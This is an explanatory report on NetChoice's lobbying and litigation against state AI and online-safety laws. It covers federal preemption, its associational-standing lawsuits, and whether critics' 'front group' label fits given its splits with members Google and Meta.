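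Colorado's SB 24-205 was a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. When xAI sued to block it in April 2026, NetChoice issued a statement of support instead of bringing its own case. The group argued that AI development involves "protected editorial judgments" at every stage, and that Colorado was unconstitutionally regulating developers in other states. The argument about editorial judgments suits a chatbot better than software that scores loan applicants. The Justice Department joined xAI's side later that month. By July NetChoice was calling SB 24-205 Colorado's "previous" AI law.

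NetChoice testified against AI bills in at least five more states in the spring of 2026. One of the bills, Michigan's SB 760, has the same "LEAD for Kids" name as AB 1064, and NetChoice (2026) called it "constitutionally and technically flawed". In Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) said a chatbot bill's vague standards and strict liability would make companies censor too much or withdraw useful tools.

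The Illinois testimony is more specific than the California letter. NetChoice (2026) argued that SB 316's definition of an "AI companion" would cover ordinary business software. It also argued that the bill would hold companies responsible for what they should have known about users, which would push them to collect more personal data. Any law that treats minors differently involves this trade-off, because companies have to find out which users are minors.

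### Federal preemption

NetChoice wants Congress to override state AI laws and set one national standard. In May 2025 it praised a House proposal for a moratorium on state AI rules, saying that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, NetChoice applauded President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* describes the federal government as the "appropriate regulator" for AI tools because people use them across state lines. In 2026 NetChoice welcomed a White House plan for Congress to override state AI laws, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports.

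The bill NetChoice liked best was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). NetChoice called it "a great start" but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to rules on sharing data, which it said could expose trade secrets. So NetChoice accepts some federal regulation, but it tried to lighten the duties that came with preemption.

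NetChoice also argues against state bills by pointing to the prospect of a federal law. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) told Connecticut legislators that SB 5 would add to a patchwork of state laws just as Washington was moving toward a uniform framework, and suggested that they pass only the bill's education provisions. In Tennessee, NetChoice (2026) warned that SB 2171 would conflict with "a clear federal policy favoring AI deregulation". But a policy does not displace a state law, and NetChoice made a similar point to the FTC in July. It said a non-binding statement would not protect companies from state attorneys general, and asked for a report urging Congress to pass an express preemption clause.

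Congress has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the Senate and Connecticut as defeats for the industry on preemption, and says that in late November Congress was weighing a "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. States keep legislating. Illinois now requires outside audits of some large AI developers, according to Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026). Audits were among the things NetChoice disliked in the federal draft.

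### How the lawsuits work

NetChoice can sue on behalf of its members under a rule called associational standing. It must show that at least one member could sue on its own, that the case fits NetChoice's purpose, and that the court can decide the case without individual members taking part.

NetChoice usually sues before a law takes effect. It filed its Vermont case in November 2026, about five weeks before the law's start date. It argued that the state had not clearly defined the age checks it wanted, Sugue reported. If the judge grants a preliminary injunction, members do not have to comply while the case continues. However, because the law has not yet taken effect, the court must rely on predictions of how it will work in practice.

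NetChoice uses its court wins to support later challenges. A Colorado judge blocked that state's social media warning labels in 2025, and NetChoice (2026) cited the ruling when it challenged similar labels in Minnesota. In November 2026 it sued New York over warning labels too. Lilly's letter to Newsom likewise quoted an earlier case in which NetChoice had challenged a California children's privacy law. NetChoice also followed through on his warning about AB 56, since its list of cases now includes one over California's "Censorship Labels".

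NetChoice's court record is more mixed than its publicity suggests. Its *Litigation Center* page lists wins in Tennessee, Texas and Arkansas, but the Ohio "victory" it also lists only keeps an appeals court ruling from taking effect while NetChoice seeks Supreme Court review. Its best-known win, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), was also partial. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back to the lower courts, although the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the answer might differ if a platform left those choices to an AI tool. NetChoice's argument that AI development is editorial work therefore extends *Moody* to a question the Court has not decided.

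On 9 September 2025, less than three weeks before Lilly's letter, NetChoice also lost much of its case against SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that NetChoice lacked standing to challenge the feed restrictions and the parental controls. Whether a feed expresses a message depends on how each company's algorithm works, so the court needed evidence from the companies. The court upheld a default privacy setting and blocked only a rule that hid "likes" from minors. Large platforms then sued California under their own names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

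The ruling could make it harder for NetChoice to challenge AI laws, because chatbots also work differently from company to company. A developer that sues for itself, as xAI did in Colorado, avoids this problem. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) appears on a NetChoice web page that lists 27 of the group's cases, none of which has a label indicating an AI law.

In AI cases, NetChoice has instead filed amicus briefs, which let an outsider advise the court without needing standing. Besides its briefs on AB 2655 and in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, it has backed Anthropic in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, where music publishers accuse the company of training its models on song lyrics without permission. Anthropic is not on NetChoice's member lists, but a ruling against the company could expose members that train their own models to similar claims.

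## What journalists and watchdogs report, and whether "front group" fits

A front group presents itself as independent while serving sponsors who direct it or hide their role. Groups that advocate tighter regulation of technology companies have called NetChoice a front group, mostly in debates about child safety and antitrust. News organisations usually call it a trade group or a lobbying group.

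### Who uses the phrase

Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, writes that large technology companies are trying to overturn popular reforms, such as those on child safety and misinformation, "while hiding behind a front group". The Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's Corrupt DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report mainly about Amazon's fight against antitrust legislation, calls NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the CCIA "industry front groups".

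The Tech Oversight Project uses "front group" very loosely. It applies the term to all 596 organisations that, by its count, Amazon helped to fund in 2022. By that standard, the universities on Amazon's 2025 list would also be front groups.

Accountable Tech also recommended the phrase to other campaigners. *New Message Research* (2024), its memo with Tech Justice Law Project, lists "hiding behind a front group" among its key messages. The memo cites polling in which voters worried most about companies that hide their attacks on regulation behind industry lobbying groups. The phrase may still be accurate, but it began as campaign language and needs checking.

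Some of the claims about NetChoice are wrong or exaggerated. Accountable Tech names Apple as one of the companies working through NetChoice, although Apple is not a member. It also accuses Snap and X of funding lawsuits to overturn the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which was still a bill in Congress. The memo describes NetChoice as working to "overturn tech regulations" in 27 states, but most of the documents it cites are testimony and letters against proposed bills.

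Accountable Tech doesn't name its own funders on its web page about NetChoice or in the memo. This doesn't weaken the evidence it presents, but it criticises NetChoice for the same kind of omission.

Reporters choose more neutral words:

- **The New York Times:** *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment's Reach*, a profile from October 2024, calls NetChoice "a powerful tech lobby" and says that tech giants back it.
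- **Marketplace:** Marketplace uses "trade group", though its presenter also called NetChoice "Big Tech's top political lobbyist".
- **Coverage of AI bills:** The Daily Journal wrote "the trade group NetChoice" in its story on the 2025 veto letter, and Bloomberg Government wrote "industry organizations" in its story on New York's RAISE Act.
- **Biometric Update:** Biometric Update is more hostile. It calls NetChoice the "legal lobby" of social media firms and faults it for describing itself without mentioning that Meta, TikTok and Snap are members.

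Nobody seems to have called NetChoice a front group for its work on AI bills. The closest remark came in March 2026, when Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told the news site Transformer that technology lobbyists were using "proxy groups" to create the appearance of local support for weak chatbot bills. Transformer does not quote her naming NetChoice.

### The critics' case

NetChoice does not reveal who pays for most of its work, so a legislator who receives its testimony cannot find out whether one company financed the campaign behind it. The critics argue more broadly that companies benefit by letting NetChoice defend unpopular positions while keeping their own names out of the debate. Isaiah Poritz, a Bloomberg Law reporter, did not use the word "front" but made the same point when he told Marketplace that NetChoice "gives cover" to technology companies.

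Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* counts at least a dozen technology trade groups active in state capitals and calls them a "force multiplier" for members, which often have their own lobbyists. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine representative whose strict privacy bill failed after business groups fought it, said she had very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon; organisations had lobbied on their behalf. The same company can belong to several of these groups, so what sounds to a legislator like broad agreement may come from groups with overlapping funders.

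The groups also cite one another's work. *Working the Refs*, a May 2023 article by the Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog, describes how the groups used NetChoice's lawsuit against California's children's design code to discourage other states from passing similar laws. The Chamber of Progress raised the lawsuit in Connecticut, and the CCIA warned legislators in Minnesota and New Mexico of "constitutional concerns". In Maryland, a TechNet witness mentioned the case without telling the committee that it was brought by NetChoice, whose general counsel was on the same panel.

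The critics' best evidence that NetChoice is a front group is the testimony of its general counsel, Carl Szabo, at a Maryland Senate hearing on 8 March 2023. He introduced himself as a lifelong Maryland resident and a parent whose wife is a child therapist, and did not say that he worked for NetChoice. When Senator Benjamin Kramer challenged him, Szabo replied, "I don't work for Big Tech." He described NetChoice as a small business with 11 employees and revenue that was "not that big". The employee count was about right, but NetChoice had taken in $34.1 million the year before. Concealing an employer from a legislative committee is what people usually mean by a front, but one witness's conduct does not show how NetChoice normally operates.

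The Tech Transparency Project found a smaller example on NetChoice's website, which promoted statements by IMDb and Goodreads employees supporting NetChoice's California lawsuit. The statements did not mention that Amazon owns both services.

Accountable Tech also complains that companies praise safeguards while paying NetChoice to oppose them. Snap and X, both NetChoice members, endorsed KOSA in January 2024. On 5 February, NetChoice argued that its court wins in California, Arkansas and Ohio exposed the bill's legal problems. The New York Times later reported that KOSA had stalled partly because of NetChoice.

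Accountable Tech's example about Google is weaker, because a company can support a principle and still object to how one state wrote it into law. In October 2023 Google said that laws based on "age-appropriate design principles" could be good models, while NetChoice was suing to block a California law with a similar name.

### The reply

NetChoice publishes its list of members, and almost every news story about it mentions Meta or Google. In testimony to Connecticut legislators on SB 5, an AI bill, NetChoice called itself "a trade association of leading online businesses".

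NetChoice was less open in that testimony about which businesses it represents. It described its members as "businesses of all sizes that rely on artificial intelligence technologies", which sounds like a group of companies that use AI. Its largest members also build AI, but a legislator would have to look up the membership to learn that.

Speaking for members is also the normal job of a trade association, and it is not unusual for a company to join several. Lynette Spillman, a University of Notre Dame sociologist who wrote a book on such groups, told Pluribus News that large corporations can join any number of them "as a sort of insurance policy". She said there was no conclusive evidence that associations generally help their members' profits directly. A company that sees its dues as insurance may not closely follow what the association does from week to week.

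NetChoice won an injunction against Maine's law on minors' use of online services more than a decade before its income jumped in 2021. Its recent funders therefore did not invent the argument it makes today about children and the internet, although their money lets it make that argument in many more states.

Some civil-liberties groups object to the same kinds of law as NetChoice. In a letter of 31 August, *A.B. 1709* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Newsom to veto a California bill that it said would work as a ban on social media for people under 16 and cut young people off from essential information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also opposed the Texas and Florida content moderation laws, but for different reasons from NetChoice's. Poritz said that many such groups still think states should be able to regulate large platforms in some ways. NetChoice has a more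 general dislike of regulation.

Calvert (2024), in *Flipping Frames on the New York Times's NetChoice Profile*, defends NetChoice at more length. He argues that the Times prejudiced readers by using phrases such as "Big Tech" and by linking to a story about grieving parents when it introduced KOSA. In his view, NetChoice is holding courts to long-standing First Amendment principles, not redefining speech. He has a point about the wording, but the wording doesn't bear on who directs NetChoice. Calvert wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, one of the think tanks that received a grant from NetChoice that year. His post doesn't mention the grant. It does link to an argument for KOSA by John Yoo, also of the institute, so the grant evidently didn't commit everyone there to the same position.

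NetChoice does not seem to have published a direct answer to the "front group" charge. Szabo's reply in Maryland comes closest, but it was true only in the sense that NetChoice paid his salary. NetChoice's statement to Pluribus News that member companies have no vote on its positions is a better answer. That fits its tax return, though a large payer would not need a vote to have influence.

### Bills that split NetChoice from its members

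NetChoice has opposed several measures that some of its largest members supported in public.

| Measure | Members on record | NetChoice |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA (federal, 2024) | Snap and X in favour | Opposed it |
| Louisiana HB 570 (2025) | Meta and X in favour, Google against | Testified against it |
| California AB 1043 (2025) | Google and Meta in favour | Asked for a veto |
| Alabama HB 161 (2026) | Meta in favour | Predicted that a court would block it |

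The Louisiana and Alabama bills make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Meta likes this approach because it puts the main burden on Apple and Google, which run the largest app stores. Google says Meta is trying to offload its own responsibilities.

Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025) reports that NetChoice's witness, former North Carolina legislator Jason Saine, told a Louisiana Senate committee that the app-store approach was not what "a majority of the folks who are involved in the tech industry" considered right. He also argued that the bill would endanger privacy and violate the First Amendment, but the committee passed it.

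Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025) reports that NetChoice had ten active lawsuits over age verification by July 2025, some against laws that Meta preferred. Meta had left the Chamber of Progress the year before but was still a member of NetChoice. Three people familiar with the funding said Meta was also helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition campaigning for app-store age checks, which would mean it was funding groups on both sides of the dispute. Neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered questions about the funding.

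These fights are good evidence that Meta does not control NetChoice, but weaker evidence that NetChoice is independent of its members as a whole. Google also opposed the Louisiana bill, so NetChoice could have been following Google, or the majority Saine described.

AB 1043 is a better test because Google and Meta both supported it. The law requires operating systems and app stores to send apps the user's age bracket, which a parent enters when setting up the device. In *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025), a 9 September press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, Google called the bill "one of the most thoughtful approaches" so far, and Meta applauded Wicks for advancing it. Twenty days later, NetChoice asked Newsom to veto it.

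In his letter, Lilly acknowledged that the bill's sponsor had tried to meet NetChoice's concerns. But he objected that app stores would still have to collect and store detailed age data, which hackers and predators might exploit, and said the bill's real purpose was to restrict lawful content. After Newsom signed the bill, NetChoice went further and said the law would require app stores to "verify user identities". The law actually relies on a parent's word, as Biometric Update's *Regulations, but not for us* explains, and one critic in that article dismisses it as a "nothing burger" for that reason.

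NetChoice also seems less opposed to age signals than its veto request suggests. *The App Store "Accountability" Act Takes Power From Parents*, its campaign page against a federal bill, argues that parents should attest to their children's ages and that signals should go only to apps that are age-restricted or treat children differently. That is fairly close to the design of AB 1043.

NetChoice split with Google and Meta, its two best-known members, over AB 1043. The simplest explanation is that NetChoice follows its own principles even when those members disagree. A front for the two companies would have stayed quiet. Other members may have wanted the veto, but NetChoice did not adopt Google and Meta's public position.

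The companies could also have been supporting the bill publicly while benefiting from NetChoice's opposition. Meta gained goodwill by endorsing the bill, and it would benefit from the law because app stores would do the age checks. If NetChoice persuaded Newsom to veto the bill or a court to block the law, Meta would escape a rule that gives it firm knowledge of which users are children, without having to oppose anything itself. Biometric Update takes this view of Alabama, writing that Meta "both supports the law and threatens it with a lawsuit". But NetChoice's witness, Justin Hill, made the threat, so that description is accurate only if he spoke for Meta on a bill Meta wanted.

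Knowing what the companies told NetChoice in private would help settle whether "front group" fits. Two people told Insurance Journal that Meta had tried and failed to persuade the CCIA to stop fighting bills Meta supported, which suggests that Meta really disagreed with that group. There is no similar report about NetChoice. Meta says on its website only that it does not always agree with the groups it joins, which could be true whether or not NetChoice is a front group.

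### Two campaigns by Google

Reporters have found stronger evidence of hidden corporate lobbying in a case that did not involve NetChoice. AB 566, a 2025 California privacy bill, required web browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their personal information. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, took no public position. But in April it emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against the bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*.

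The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which claims to represent small businesses and lists Google and Amazon as funders. The council had earlier published a list of 5,000 supposed small-business members, but when Politico contacted businesses on it, many denied belonging to the group. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, did not know about Google's emails until a reporter asked him.

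The Markup proved Google's role through people who had received its emails, including Navah Hopkins, a business owner in Rhode Island. State filings also show that Google lobbied on AB 566 and paid almost $100,000 that year to CalChamber, which openly opposed the bill. The filings do not tie that payment to AB 566, so the emails, which show Google organising opposition under another group's name, are the more important evidence.

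Google's role in the 2026 chatbot bills is less certain. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resemble an Oregon law but are easier on companies. Five exempt chatbots that are part of another service, and that exemption could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also limit who can sue and when a company must treat a user as a child.

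Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. The shared wording suggests that someone coordinated the bills but does not establish that Google drafted them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

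Neither kind of proof is publicly known for NetChoice's work on AI. Nobody appears to have published an email in which a member asks it to oppose AB 1064 or SB 7, or a company draft whose wording reappears in Lilly's letter. No payment for an AI campaign is known either. The closest known payment is the CCIA's grant towards platform lawsuits, which had nothing to do with AI.
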